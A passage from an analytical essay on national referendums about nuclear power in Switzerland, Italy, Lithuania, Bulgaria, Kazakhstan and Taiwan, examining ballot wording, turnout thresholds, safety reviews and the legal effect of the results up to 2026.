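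On 18 May 2003, about 34% voted for the phase-out and 42% for the new moratorium, on a turnout of about 50%. Support for each was about 13 points lower than for the corresponding proposal in 1990. Fading memories of Chernobyl, 17 years earlier, are a plausible cause, since Swedes had also become less willing to give up nuclear power since the accident.

But the 2003 proposals were also stricter. In 1990 the phase-out had no date, whereas *Strom ohne Atom* would have closed three reactors almost immediately. Under *MoratoriumPlus*, people who only wanted to pause construction also had to accept new limits on existing plants. Some people could have voted yes in 1990 and no in 2003 without changing their minds about nuclear power. If some did, support for the 1990 proposals fell by less than 13 points. The ballot was also unusually crowded. Bundesrat (2003) lists nine proposals, seven of them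 popular initiatives, and voters rejected all seven.

After voters rejected *MoratoriumPlus*, Switzerland could license new reactors again, but no company had yet applied to build one. The new Nuclear Energy Act, which came into force in 2005, made the framework licence for any new plant subject to an optional referendum, a power that the 1979 revision had only seemed to give voters. Any such vote would be national, so Basel could no longer hope for its own veto.

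## Italy votes after Chernobyl and after Fukushima, 1987 and 2011

Unlike their Swiss counterparts, Italian opponents of nuclear power could not put a constitutional amendment to a vote. They had only the abrogative referendum, which repeals existing law, so they could not ask voters to order a reactor closed. Instead, they had to find statutory clauses that the nuclear programme depended on and ask voters to repeal them.

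When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Italy had three nuclear plants in service, at Latina, Trino and Caorso. A fourth, on the river Garigliano, had closed in 1982. Enel, the state electricity company, was building a large plant at Montalto di Castro, on the coast north of Rome, and had begun a second plant at Trino. Governments had wanted many more since the oil crisis of 1973, but regions and municipalities kept refusing permits. In *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano*, a history based on government and party archives, Labbate (2025) attributes this resistance partly to the Seveso disaster of July 1976, when a chemical works near Milan poisoned the surrounding area. The anti-nuclear movement used the disaster to show what an accident at a nuclear plant might do.

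In June 1986 both houses of parliament suspended the energy plan that ministers had approved in March and told the government to hold a national conference on energy and safety first. Meanwhile, opponents of nuclear power campaigned for three referendums.

### Three clauses

The obvious target for the 1987 referendum was a 1975 law on the siting of nuclear plants. But the Constitutional Court had refused in 1981 to allow a referendum on most of that law, according to *Il rischio dell'atomo*, an article that the small monthly magazine *Il Margine* published shortly before the vote. The national energy plans could not be put to a referendum either, because they were not statutes. That left some clauses in laws from 1973 and 1983.

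The first question concerned who could choose the sites for nuclear plants. Under the 1975 law, a committee of ministers chose the regions that would get new plants, and each region then had five months to propose at least two locations. If a region did nothing, parliament could choose the site by passing a law. In 1983 parliament gave that power to the committee of ministers. A yes vote would remove the committee's power and return the final decision to parliament, not to the region or municipality. The state could still overrule local objections, but it would have to do so publicly, by passing a law.

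A yes vote on the second question would end the payments Enel made to regions and municipalities that hosted nuclear or coal plants. The referendum's promoters objected to putting a price on people's health. Il Margine opposed nuclear power but pointed out that supporters of nuclear power could also vote yes. They might think that the country should build the plants it needs without offering bribes, or that people living below a dam deserved compensation just as much.

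The third question was whether to repeal a 1973 law that let Enel help build and run nuclear plants abroad. Enel owned a third of Superphénix, a French reactor that had started up in 1986 and was designed to produce more plutonium than it used. Leaving such projects would cut Italian engineers off from foreign work without making any plant in Italy safer, so this question came closest to a vote on whether Italy should have a nuclear industry at all.

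None of the questions mentioned the three existing plants or the two under construction. Il Margine contrasted the questions with the Austrian vote of 1978, when people could vote yes or no on a particular reactor, and expected many Italians to find the ballot puzzling.

### The conference of February 1987

The national energy conference met in Rome from 24 to 27 February 1987. The environmental groups pulled out a few days before it began. The experts who attended mostly urged Italy to keep nuclear power, and the conference in effect confirmed the energy plan that parliament had suspended. Labbate says politicians took almost no notice. In a bill published by the Senato della Repubblica after the election that June, opponents described the conference as unbalanced, badly prepared and even worse run.

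Much of the argument in Rome was about how much energy Italy would need. In 1985 the country used the equivalent of 146 million tonnes of oil. The conference's technical commission offered three scenarios for the year 2000, of 142, 160 and 180 million tonnes, but considered only the highest realistic. Two dissenting physicists, Gianni Mattioli and Massimo Scalia, thought consumption would reach at most 160 million tonnes, even if the government did nothing to save energy. A report by Paolo Baffi, a former governor of the Bank of Italy, predicted that power stations would fall several gigawatts short of demand from 1995, and featured nuclear power prominently among the remedies.

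Italy used roughly 170 to 185 million tonnes in 2000, depending on the method of counting, so the majority's forecast was more accurate. But the country did not need reactors to meet that demand, because it used gas and imported electricity.

The safety authority was a directorate of ENEA, the state agency that also promoted nuclear technology. *Gli aspetti di sicurezza* (Naschi, 1987), a conference talk by the authority's head, covers the safety of Italy's first reactors, the standard design planned for the next ones, and future reactors that would be inherently safe. The existing plants had operating licences, and Labbate's detailed account of how Italy gave up the plants mentions no finding by the authority that they were unsafe.

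### What did 80% vote for?

The referendums were due in the spring of 1987, but parliament was dissolved early and they were postponed to November. The Senate bill alleges that politicians forced the early election to avoid them. Labbate attributes the election to a struggle over the premiership between the Socialists under Bettino Craxi and the Christian Democrats, which would have been enough to cause it.

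Almost every party recommended a yes vote on at least some of the questions. The Socialists supported all three, but said in a party document that the vote was about safety, not about whether to use nuclear power. The Christian Democrats, the largest party, recommended voting yes on the first two and no on the third. Only the small Republican and Liberal parties defended the nuclear programme.

Just over 65% of Italians voted on 8 and 9 November. According to Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»*, 80.57% voted for repeal on sites, 79.71% on payments and 71.86% on foreign plants. Support for repeal was thus about nine points lower on foreign plants than on sites. The Christian Democrats had won 34% in the June election, so this gap should have been much wider if all their voters had followed the party's advice. Italian voters seem to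 have taken less guidance from their party than the Swedes did in 1980, though some Christian Democrats may have voted no on every question or stayed at home, and neither group would show up in the gap.

Supporters of repeal wanted different things. Some wanted to close the reactors, while others only wanted to stop building until engineers had something safer. Il Margine described articles in scientific journals that promised small reactors, with about a tenth of the usual power, whose fuel could not melt even if the cooling failed. Some supporters may just have objected to the payments. The newspapers and most politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. They were probably right about the public mood, because Chernobyl had prompted the campaign, but we cannot tell from the figures how many of the 80% would have voted to close a working plant.

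### Closing the plants anyway

The government did not at first draw that conclusion. Adolfo Battaglia, the Republican minister for industry, set up an expert committee and proposed what he called a limited nuclear presence. Italy would plan no further plants for the time being, but would keep some nuclear generation and continue nuclear research. After technical checks on safety and feasibility, the government would decide by the end of January 1988 whether to finish Montalto as a nuclear plant or convert it to gas. In December 1987 Prime Minister Giovanni Goria made this policy a matter of confidence, and the Chamber of Deputies approved it.

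The January deadline passed without a decision because the Socialists in the coalition objected. On 10 March the government decided to reopen the building site at Montalto. Goria resigned the next day. His successor, Ciriaco De Mita, kept the same five parties and industry minister but dropped nuclear power, and that summer his government adopted an energy plan without it. Battaglia's experts, who had just finished their work, still called nuclear power "indispensable" for Italy to meet European targets for using less oil.

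Latina, the oldest plant, closed for good in December 1987. Caorso had stopped for refuelling in October 1986 and Trino in March 1987, and neither restarted. In July 1990 the committee of ministers ordered their permanent closure. Montalto became a conventional power station, and Enel abandoned the second plant at Trino and gave up its foreign partnerships. Only the end of the foreign partnerships followed directly from what the voters had repealed.

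Labbate concludes that giving up nuclear power was a purely political decision and that the government had at least one alternative, since none of the three questions proposed a complete exit, or could have. He relies heavily on Battaglia's own papers and shares the minister's view that Italy could not afford the exit, but the sequence of events supports him. For four months after the vote, the government kept to a nuclear policy compatible with the repeal. It changed course because a coalition partner would not accept that policy, much as Austria's reactor had stayed shut in 1985 because two parties could not agree.

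The exit was expensive. Enel had spent 6,550 billion lire (about €3.4 billion at the later conversion rate) and asked who would reimburse it. Senato della Repubblica (1989), the record of a committee sitting, puts the planned capacity lost through the nuclear decisions at 3,120 megawatts. Electricity imports rose by about 35% in 1988, which brought the lines across the Alps close to their safe limit. Much of that electricity came from French reactors, so Italians still depended on nuclear power after giving up the plants nearest to them.

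### A new law and a new agency

Silvio Berlusconi returned to office in 2008 and promised to get a quarter of Italy's electricity from nuclear power. In July 2009 parliament passed Law 99, which authorised the government to write rules for choosing sites and licensing reactors. Enel agreed with the French company EDF to study building at least four EPRs, a French type of reactor. The first EPR, at Olkiluoto in Finland, was already years late.

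Law 99 also created an Agency for Nuclear Safety to review designs and inspect plants. The government took more than a year to appoint its president, Umberto Veronesi, a well-known cancer surgeon in his eighties. At the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the agency had a board but hardly any staff or offices. Mario Monti's government abolished it that December, before it had reviewed any reactors. An inspectorate called ISIN took over as the safety regulator in 2018.

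### How a repealed law stayed on the ballot

A small opposition party, Italia dei Valori, had collected the signatures for a referendum against the revival, and the Constitutional Court admitted the question in January 2011. After Fukushima the government suspended its nuclear programme for a year, and in April it asked parliament to repeal most of the clauses the referendum was about. Under Italian law a referendum lapses if parliament repeals the contested law before the vote.

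Berlusconi explained the purpose at a press conference on 26 April. He said a referendum held so soon after the accident would have made nuclear power impossible in Italy for many years, but that public opinion might calm down after a year or two. Parliament passed the amended law in late May, less than three weeks before the vote.

The decision then fell to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, which checks whether a referendum still has a law to repeal. It applied a 1978 Constitutional Court rule that if parliament replaces a law but keeps its guiding principles, the referendum goes ahead on the replacement. The rule prevents a majority from escaping a vote by rewording the law at the last minute. On 1 June the judges found that the amended law still left nuclear power possible, and they applied the referendum question to two of its paragraphs. On 7 June the Constitutional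 Court ruled that the new question was admissible. Italians living abroad had by then been voting by post, on ballots with the old wording.

Under the first of the two paragraphs, Italy would not go ahead with its nuclear programme for now, so that it could gather more scientific evidence on safety, with the help of the new agency and taking account of decisions at European level. Read literally, a vote for repeal was a vote to remove a promise to wait for more evidence. Voters who wanted to know more before deciding could have seen this as a reason to keep the law. But the prime minister had said publicly that the pause was meant to get past the referendum, so anyone who believed him had little reason to trust that promise.

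### Four questions and one threshold

The vote took place on 12 and 13 June 2011. Giornale di Brescia reports 25.6 million votes for repeal, or 94.05%, on a turnout of 54.79%. In the province of Brescia, whose many steelworks and foundries use a great deal of electricity, 91.42% voted for repeal.

No abrogative referendum since 1995 had reached the required turnout of more than half the electorate. Supporters of nuclear power therefore had good reason to stay at home, and Berlusconi announced that he would not vote. His government had also refused to hold the referendum alongside the May local elections, which would have raised turnout.

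But Italians voted on three other questions the same day as the nuclear one. Two would repeal rules on the private management and pricing of water, and had a large campaign of their own. The third would repeal a law that let Berlusconi, then a defendant in several trials, postpone his court hearings because of his duties as prime minister. Italians receive a separate ballot paper for each question and can refuse any of them, but hardly anyone did, so turnout was almost identical on all four.

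We can't know how many people would have turned out for the nuclear question alone. Turnout was 54.79%, which was 4.79 points above the required half. If more than about one voter in eleven (4.79 ÷ 54.79 ≈ 0.087) came only because of water or Berlusconi, the nuclear question would have failed without them. That seems quite possible, though Fukushima probably also brought out people who then voted on water.

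The other questions on the ballot do less to explain the 94% vote for repeal. Most people who wanted to keep the law had reason not to vote, so that percentage is a poor measure of how Italians as a whole felt. A better measure is the share of the entire electorate that voted for repeal, which was still remarkable at about 51%. Because these voters were a majority of the electorate, a boycott could not have worked even if every opponent had joined it.

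### The reviews that were not finished

No expert safety review relevant to the Italian programme was complete when Italians voted. The government had not chosen any sites, the new agency could not yet assess a design, and regulators elsewhere were still examining the EPR reactor. In November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators had jointly told its makers to change the computer systems that control the reactor and shut it down in an emergency, because a single fault might disable both.

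In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, European Union leaders called for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the Union to find out how each would cope with an extreme earthquake or flood and with the loss of all power and cooling. The tests started on 1 June, only eleven days before the Italian vote. Plant owners reported to their national regulators by the end of October, and teams from other countries checked the regulators' reports until April 2012. In October 2012 the European Commission concluded that no plant had to close for technical reasons, but that nearly all needed improvements, at a total cost of €10 billion to €25 billion.

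Waiting for these results would have helped Italian voters only a little. The tests covered existing plants, and Italy had none running. Voters would have learned that European regulators had overlooked some dangers and that the regulators thought they could fix them. Voters could have cited either finding to support a choice they had already made.

Timing also mattered because both referendums took place while a major accident was still fresh in memory, 18 months after Chernobyl and three months after Fukushima. Promoters of the second had collected their signatures before the accident, so they did not choose to hold the vote in its aftermath. Berlusconi's wish to let opinion cool was not unreasonable in itself, but he tried to get the delay by stopping the referendum they had petitioned for.

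### The enabling law of 2026

In 2025, Giorgia Meloni's government approved a draft law on what it calls sustainable nuclear power. The Chamber of Deputies passed it on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate on 23 September by 81 to 51. It became Law 169 of 29 September and came into force on 15 October.

The law gives the government twelve months to write the actual rules, as decrees. It does not itself authorise any plant or specify where one could be built, as Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains. The environment minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, wants to present all the decrees by Christmas, according to Adnkronos' *Nucleare, i decreti entro fine anno e il percorso verso il referendum*. In its climate plan, the government estimates that nuclear power could meet 11% to 22% of Italy's electricity demand by 2050.

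The decrees will have to return to two subjects of the 1987 vote. Adnkronos' *Nucleare, pubblicata la legge delega* reports that they must set the criteria for choosing sites and provide for consultation with the municipalities concerned, and that they may compensate areas that host plants. Adnkronos' *Nucleare, approvato definitivamente dal Senato il Ddl delega al Governo* reports that opposition parties in the Senate complained about the role of local communities, waste, and the lack of any early effect on energy prices.

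Italy has also not decided who will judge whether the new plants are safe, and is once more designing its nuclear programme and its regulator at the same time. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Return Of Sustainable Nuclear Power* (2026) notes that the government has to reorganise safety supervision and consider whether to set up an independent authority. In *Nucleare*, Grandi (2026), one of the law's leading critics, asks who will give technical approval to small modular reactors, the factory-built type the government favours, when there are no prototypes to examine.

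### How long does a repeal last?

The Italian constitution does not say when parliament may restore a law that voters have repealed. The leading case is the Constitutional Court's ruling 199 of 2012, which concerned another referendum held alongside the second nuclear one in June 2011. Voters had repealed the rules that opened local public services to private companies, and less than a month after the repeal took effect, the government restored most of those rules by decree. Several regions sued, and the court struck the decree down. It held that parliament may legislate again on a subject that voters have decided, but may not restore what they repealed when neither the political situation nor the facts have changed.

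Giovanni Guzzetta, a constitutional lawyer quoted in QuiFinanza's *Il ritorno del nucleare avverrà anche senza referendum*, infers that a repeal binds parliament only as long as the political situation and public feeling stay the same. He says neither can be the same after fifteen years, so parliament was free to act. Paolo Maddalena, a former Constitutional Court judge, disagrees. He argues in *Perché la nuova legge delega sul nucleare contrasta coi referendum passati* (2026) that the law conflicts with both the 1987 and 2011 votes.

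Grandi makes the opponents' case at greater length. He argues that a change in the political situation should mean a change in what voters think, and that nobody has asked them. The subject is also the same, he says, because the new reactors would still split atoms. He questions why a referendum result should expire quickly when a statute can stay in force for decades. He would like Italians to be able to vote for a proposal as well as against a law, so that one popular vote could replace another.

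This is a fair complaint about the constitution, but Guzzetta's reading fits the 2012 ruling better. The court objected to a government that ignored a vote within weeks, whereas Italy has held three general elections since 2011. A court would also struggle to apply Grandi's test, because it could learn what voters now think only from opinion polls, which are little help. QuiFinanza cites one from June 2024 in which 81% opposed nuclear power, and others about a year later in which 57% to 61% favoured it, depending on the type of reactor. Opinion can hardly have moved so far in a year. Wording probably explains much of the difference, since the later polls used terms such as "new" or "sustainable" nuclear power. Only 18% of Italians regarded the two referendums as final.

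A narrow majority of the whole electorate voted for repeal in 2011. Grandi also says that a majority did so in 1987, but this cannot be true of that year's third question, where 72% of a 65% turnout is only 47% of the electorate.

The Constitutional Court may yet have to decide the matter. In *Il testo dell'audizione di Alfiero Grandi*, his testimony to a Senate committee in July, Grandi (2026) wanted to go to the court first and keep a referendum as the last resort. Citizens cannot challenge a law there directly, but a region can within 60 days of the law's publication, and a judge can refer a law that is relevant to a case before them. Much will depend on the government's decrees, because nobody can tell whether they restore the repealed rules until they are written.

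### A third referendum

The government has no duty to hold another vote, but opponents can force one with 500,000 signatures. Pichetto Fratin calls this entirely natural in a democracy and expects a referendum in 2028 or 2029. The filing rules prevent an earlier one. CityNow's *Ponte sullo Stretto, richiesta di referendum abrogativo in Cassazione* (2026), which covers a different campaign, reports that promoters must file their signatures between 1 January and 30 September, and may not file at all in the year before the term of either house of parliament ends. The nuclear law came into force two weeks too late for signatures to be filed in 2026, and parliament's term ends in October 2027.

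The law also bars filing for six months after the call for a general election. If the election is in autumn 2027, opponents can file in 2028 and Italians would vote between April and June 2029. An election in early spring 2027 might just allow a vote in 2028. In October 2026 Grandi was urging opponents to start informing the public at once, but they had not begun to collect signatures.

They would again need more than half of the electorate to vote. Turnout in the abrogative referendums of 2016, 2022 and 2025 was between about 20% and 32%.

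## Votes in Lithuania, Bulgaria, Taiwan and Kazakhstan, 2008 to 2026

In Switzerland and Italy, opponents of nuclear power forced most of the referendums. Since 2008, supporters of nuclear power have also used referendums to try to save a reactor, revive a cancelled project or end a phase-out. In Lithuania, Bulgaria and Taiwan they won a clear majority, but turnout was too low for the result to be binding.

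### Lithuania, Bulgaria and Kazakhstan

Lithuania's Ignalina plant had two reactors of the Chernobyl type, and the country had promised to close both when it joined the European Union. One shut down at the end of 2004. On 12 October 2008, Lithuania held a consultative referendum on whether to keep the other running for as long as it was technically safe, but no longer than it took to build a new plant. The remaining reactor supplied about 70% of the country's electricity, and around nine in ten voters chose yes. But the referendum needed a turnout of more than half to be valid, and only 48% voted. The yes votes came from about 43% of the whole electorate, well above the quarter that Taiwan's rule requires.

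The reactor closed on 31 December 2009. It would probably have closed even with a higher turnout, because Lithuania could not change its accession treaty alone. On voting day the reactor had an operating licence from the Lithuanian safety regulator, but Western governments held that no affordable upgrade could bring the design up to their standards. The ballot mentioned technical safety but did not specify whose judgment of it would count.

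Four years later, on 14 October 2012, nearly two thirds of Lithuanian voters opposed building a new plant at Visaginas, next to Ignalina. The government had chosen the Japanese company Hitachi to build a single large reactor, but no regulator had yet reviewed the complete plant for a construction licence. In 2008 voters could keep a plant they already had, whereas in 2012 they faced a bill of several billion euros, a year and a half after Fukushima, so the two results do not show that Lithuanians had turned against nuclear power itself. This time turnout was 53%, so the result was valid, though not binding. Both referendums took place on the day of a parliamentary election and had almost the same turnout as the election, so their validity depended mainly on interest in the election. The Social Democrats, who had criticised the project, won the 2012 election, and their government shelved it.

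Bulgaria's government cancelled a partly built nuclear plant at Belene in 2012. The opposition Socialists collected enough signatures to force a referendum, but the governing majority removed the name Belene from the question. On 27 January 2013, Bulgarians voted on whether to develop nuclear power by building a new plant. The question specified no site or design, so no safety review could answer it. About 61% voted yes, on a turnout of just over 20%. The result would have bound parliament only if turnout had matched that of the last parliamentary election, about 60%. Because turnout passed 20%, parliament still had to debate the question, and it confirmed the cancellation a month later.

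Turnout was not a problem in Kazakhstan. On 6 October 2024, in a referendum called by President Tokayev, 71% voted to build a nuclear power plant, on an official turnout of 64%. The government favoured a site at Ulken on Lake Balkhash but was still considering suppliers from Russia, China, France and South Korea. Nobody had chosen the reactor, so no safety review of the plant could exist. Voters who would accept a French reactor but not a Russian one could not express that preference on the ballot. In June 2025 the government picked Russia's Rosatom to lead the project.

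The 71% is also weaker evidence of public opinion than the same figure would be in Sweden or Switzerland. Critics said the authorities detained anti-nuclear activists before the vote and refused to permit protests. Many Kazakhs had reason to be wary, since the Soviet Union tested hundreds of nuclear weapons in their country. Without a free campaign, no one can know how many of them the opponents would have persuaded.

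### Taiwan repeals a deadline, 2018

Taiwan has held four national votes on nuclear power since 2018. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has governed since 2016, wanted a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025 and wrote that deadline into the Electricity Act. On 24 November 2018, voters chose to repeal the clause by 5,895,560 votes to 4,014,215, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). The clause was removed from the Act on 2 December. The following month the economics minister, Shen Jong-chin, said that no plant would get an extension or restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*.

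The government could take this position because the repeal removed the duty to close the reactors without creating a duty to keep them open. Their licences still expired after 40 years. 核安會 (2025), a briefing by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, describes the old rules, which required an operator to apply for renewal at least five years before a licence expired. That deadline had already passed for the four reactors at Chinshan and Kuosheng when Taiwan voted. The state-owned utility, Taipower, could still apply only for the two at Maanshan, on the island's southern tip, by July 2019 and May 2020, but it let both deadlines pass. Maanshan's second reactor shut down on 17 May 2025, leaving Taiwan without nuclear power in the year that the repealed clause had set.

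All the reactors running in 2018 had operating licences, but the regulator had not approved any of them to run beyond 40 years.

### Lungmen and three other questions, 2021

Like Austria's Zwentendorf, Taiwan's fourth nuclear plant, Lungmen, never operated. Construction of its two large reactors began in 1999 and cost about NT$280 billion (more than US$9 billion). In 2014, after large protests, the Kuomintang (KMT), then in government and now in opposition, sealed the unfinished plant. Lungmen never received an operating licence, and Taipower had already sent the unused fuel back to the United States when Taiwanese voted on whether to start the plant on 18 December 2021. About 53% voted no. Yes votes came to only about 19% of the electorate, too few for the proposal to pass even if nobody had voted against it.

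The ballot that day had three other questions, on pork imports, a gas terminal near an algal reef, and whether to hold referendums on election days. The KMT recommended voting yes on all four, and the DPP recommended voting no. Support ranged only from 47.2% for Lungmen to 49.0% for holding referendums on election days. Such similar results would be unlikely if people had judged each question independently, so most voters probably followed a party. Some KMT supporters seem to have made an exception for Lungmen, which received slightly less support than the other proposals.

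Because the question about dates failed, referendums stayed on separate days in August, when fewer people vote, and this mattered for nuclear power as well.

### Maanshan and the competent authority, 2025

In May 2025, days before Maanshan's last reactor closed, the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party used their joint majority to change the licensing law so that operators could apply to run a plant for up to 20 more years, even after its licence had expired. The two parties also called a referendum for 23 August on whether Maanshan should continue to operate once "the competent authority" (Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission) had confirmed that there were no safety concerns.

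Under this wording, voters decide whether they want the plant if it is safe enough, which doesn't require them to know how a reactor vessel ages. The regulator decides whether the plant is safe enough, without having to judge whether Taiwan needs the electricity. The plant runs only if both agree. *我國核電廠再運轉之規劃及推動現況*, a report to the legislature by the regulator, 核安會, separates the two questions in the same way, leaving energy policy to the economics ministry.

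However, the condition was already law. The amended Article 6, quoted in the commission's *核三廠運轉執照換發案再運轉計畫審查作業規劃* (核安會, 2026), allows a plant with an expired licence to run again only after the commission has confirmed that it raises no safety concerns and has renewed the licence. The commission would therefore have had a veto whatever the result. But a valid yes would have obliged the government to act. The commission can only review an application from Taipower, which belongs to the government, and the government wanted the plant closed. Critics who called the vote a waste of time because of the veto, as reported by Dawn (2025), therefore went too far.

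The phrase "no safety concerns" was a bigger problem because it sounds like a promise of no danger, which nobody can make about a reactor. Voters who took it literally and voted yes agreed to more danger than they realised. Under the law, a plant qualifies if its equipment sufficiently protects public health and safety, its environmental effects are within the rules, and its operator is competent and solvent. The commission would decide how much protection is sufficient, just as somebody had to decide what counted as the "complete safety" that Sweden's 1977 law demanded for waste.

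Voters who supported restarting Maanshan also had to agree before any safety review of the restart had been done. The commission had published draft rules for such a review only three weeks before the vote. Taipower's chairman, Tseng Wen-sheng, argued in a televised debate that it was too early to vote because nobody had defined the safety concerns, let alone resolved them. Voting first has an advantage, since the inspections take one and a half to two years and would be wasted if the public did not want the plant. But people who vote first accept whatever level of remaining danger the regulator later finds tolerable.

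### Why 74% was not enough

The vote was 4,341,432 in favour and 1,511,693 against, or 74.2% yes. Passing required 5,000,523 yes votes, a quarter of the electorate, so the proposal fell 659,091 short. Turnout was 29.5%. With the same split, a turnout of about 34% would have been enough.

An approval threshold is supposed to stop a small, unrepresentative group from deciding for everyone. There is little sign that the voters in August were unrepresentative on this question. Earlier that month, a Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation poll using the same wording found that 66.4% agreed and 22.1% disagreed. Leaving out the undecided, 75% were in favour, almost exactly the share in the referendum. DPP supporters were evenly divided, even though President Lai Ching-te had advised a no vote. The threshold measured turnout on a Saturday in August, a month after a round of recall votes on legislators.

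The local results support this. More than a quarter of the electorate voted yes in only three of Taiwan's 22 counties and cities: Nantou, Hsinchu County and Taichung. All three held further recall votes that day, which gave people another reason to turn out. In Nantou, where the recalls covered the entire county, turnout was 47%.

Chou Chun-mi, the magistrate of Pingtung County, where the Maanshan plant sits on an earthquake fault, told local media that residents found it unacceptable for the whole country to decide on a restart, according to DW. Most of those who voted there still supported the restart, with 57% in favor in Pingtung and 60.7% in Hengchun, the host township, though support was lower than elsewhere. Only 6,830 of Hengchun's 24,992 eligible voters took part. With so few votes, plant workers could have tilted the result, as one resident quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks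 full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026) suspected.

### The restart review

The failed referendum barred the authorities from putting the same proposal to voters for two years but did not bar a restart. Lai accepted the result and said nuclear safety was a scientific issue that one referendum could not fully resolve. He asked the commission to finish its rules and Taipower to start inspecting its old reactors. In November 2025 the economics ministry approved Taipower's finding that Maanshan and Kuosheng could probably run again and that Chinshan could not. On 27 March 2026 Taipower applied to renew Maanshan's licence.

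The government had campaigned for a no vote, but within months of winning it was preparing a restart. The 4.3 million yes votes may have had some influence, but the government had other reasons. Lai cited electricity demand from artificial intelligence, the European Union's carbon levy on imports, and Taiwan's dependence on fuel imported by sea. By the time Taipower applied, a war in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a third of Taiwan's gas normally passes.

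The review has two parts. In one, Taipower must show how it will return a plant in decommissioning to working order. It must check and repair equipment, retrain staff and restore operating procedures, then report on the work. In the other, it must show that the reactors could run safely for up to 20 more years. This requires studies of ageing parts, radiation and earthquake resistance, and a recheck of every calculation that assumed a 40-year life. Taipower may not load fuel until the commission has accepted both parts and renewed the licence.

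On 24 September 2026 the commission approved the restart plan after three rounds of review and 589 comments, UA.News' *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan* reports. The approval covers a programme of work and is not a finding that the plant is safe. Taipower still has to do the work and finish the ageing and earthquake studies. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, says the plant could restart in 2028 at the earliest, while an environmental group, the Green Citizens' Action Alliance, thinks Taipower may need two to five years before the next review can begin. Environmentalists dispute the environment ministry's view that a licence renewal needs no formal environmental impact assessment, and a court may have to settle the point.

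Opponents worry that political pressure could speed up the review. In March, a KMT legislator asked whether the gas shortage justified a faster restart. Chen Min-jen, the commission's head, answered that the plant would still need a safety inspection even if the president issued an emergency order, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lawmaker asks if Taiwan could restart nuclear plant amid Middle East war* (2026).

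### A valid yes, November 2026

The KMT and its ally had meanwhile changed the law so that referendums could again take place on election days. On 28 November 2026, alongside local elections, Taiwanese voted on whether the government should give up its nuclear-free homeland policy and turn to nuclear power "to revitalise the economy". The question did not name a plant or mention safety, and the safety review of the plant closest to restarting was unfinished. The proposal passed with 62% of the valid votes.

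| Vote | Turnout | Yes, share of valid votes | Yes, share of electorate | Also voted on that day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, repeal the 2025 deadline | 55% | 59.5% | 30% | Local elections | Passed |
| 2021, start up Lungmen | 41% | 47.2% | 19% | Three other referendum questions | Failed |
| 2025, restart Maanshan if safe | 29.5% | 74.2% | 21.7% | Recalls in some districts | Failed |
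| 2026, end the nuclear-free policy | 62.8% | 62.0% | 37.2% | Local elections | Passed |

The most popular of the four proposals failed, and the two that passed were both voted on the same day as local elections. Compared with 2025, the yes side gained about 3.09 million votes and the no side 3.05 million. Joule Post attributes the different outcome to turnout, which does explain why only the later vote met the threshold. But turnout alone does not easily explain why the yes share fell by 12 points, because the 2025 poll had found the wider public just as favourable as those who voted. The new question no longer included a safety condition, and it directly opposed a policy of the governing party on a day when people were also choosing between the parties. Either change could have reduced support.

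There had also been little debate. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), barely saw the subject in KMT slogans or flyers. Huang thought the party had used the referendum to bring out its voters for the local elections.

The election commission confirmed the result on 4 December. *核電公投通過後呢* (林, 2026) explains that the legal effect depends on the type of referendum. When voters repeal a clause of a law, as in 2018, it lapses within days. The 2026 question concerned a major policy, so the government must take the steps needed to carry it out and may not reverse the decision for two years, but it has no deadline for restarting a reactor. The Basic Environment Act of 2002 still commits Taiwan to becoming nuclear-free, and only parliament can amend it.

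The cabinet said it respected the result and repeated its three conditions for nuclear power: assured safety, a solution for the waste, and social consensus. A vote gives no information about the first two, but a national referendum is the most direct test of social consensus that Taiwanese law provides. If the government decides that 62% is not a consensus, it can put off a restart indefinitely, whatever the regulator finds. The votes in districts with nuclear facilities give it some reason for caution. People News' *「廢除非核家園」公投過關* reports that Gongliao, where Lungmen stands, voted no by 3,036 to 2,405, and that Lanyu, an island that stores low-level radioactive waste, voted no by 1,004 to 991.

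## Switzerland bans new reactors and reconsiders, 2011 to 2027

Under Switzerland's Nuclear Energy Act, experts report on a proposed reactor before citizens can demand a vote on its licence. Taiwan, by contrast, voted in 2025 on a restart that the regulator had not yet reviewed. Three applications for new reactors were partway through the Swiss procedure when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011.

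### The framework licence

A company that wants to build a nuclear plant in Switzerland first applies for a framework licence, which sets the project's site, purpose and main features, such as its approximate output. The Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI), an independent regulator since 2009, reviews the application. Other federal offices examine the effects on the environment and land use, and an advisory panel, the Nuclear Safety Commission (KNS), comments on ENSI's report. The cantons and the public can also respond.

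The Federal Council then decides whether to grant the licence, and parliament has to approve its decision. If 50,000 voters sign a petition within 100 days, the licence goes to an optional referendum. A company that gets this licence still needs a construction permit and an operating licence. ENSI reviews the plant again at both stages, but voters have no say in either.

A deep repository for radioactive waste goes through the same steps. According to a ruling published by Omnilex, a Swiss legal database, the Federal Council will probably not decide on the repository's framework licence until 2029. The Swiss may therefore vote on the repository long before they vote on a reactor.

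### What ENSI found in 2010

In 2008, electricity companies applied to build three nuclear plants, two to replace the old reactors at Beznau and Mühleberg and one new plant in the Niederamt, the area around Gösgen. KNS's *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten des ENSI zum Rahmenbewilligungsgesuch der EKKB AG* (2010) describes the Beznau project broadly enough to fit several designs, as a light water reactor (the most common type) with an output of 1,450 megawatts, give or take 20%.

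ENSI finished its reports in September 2010 and published them in November. In a fact sheet, it judged all three sites suitable in principle but attached conditions and left some questions for the construction permit.

| Subject | Finding | Conditions and open questions |
|---|---|---|
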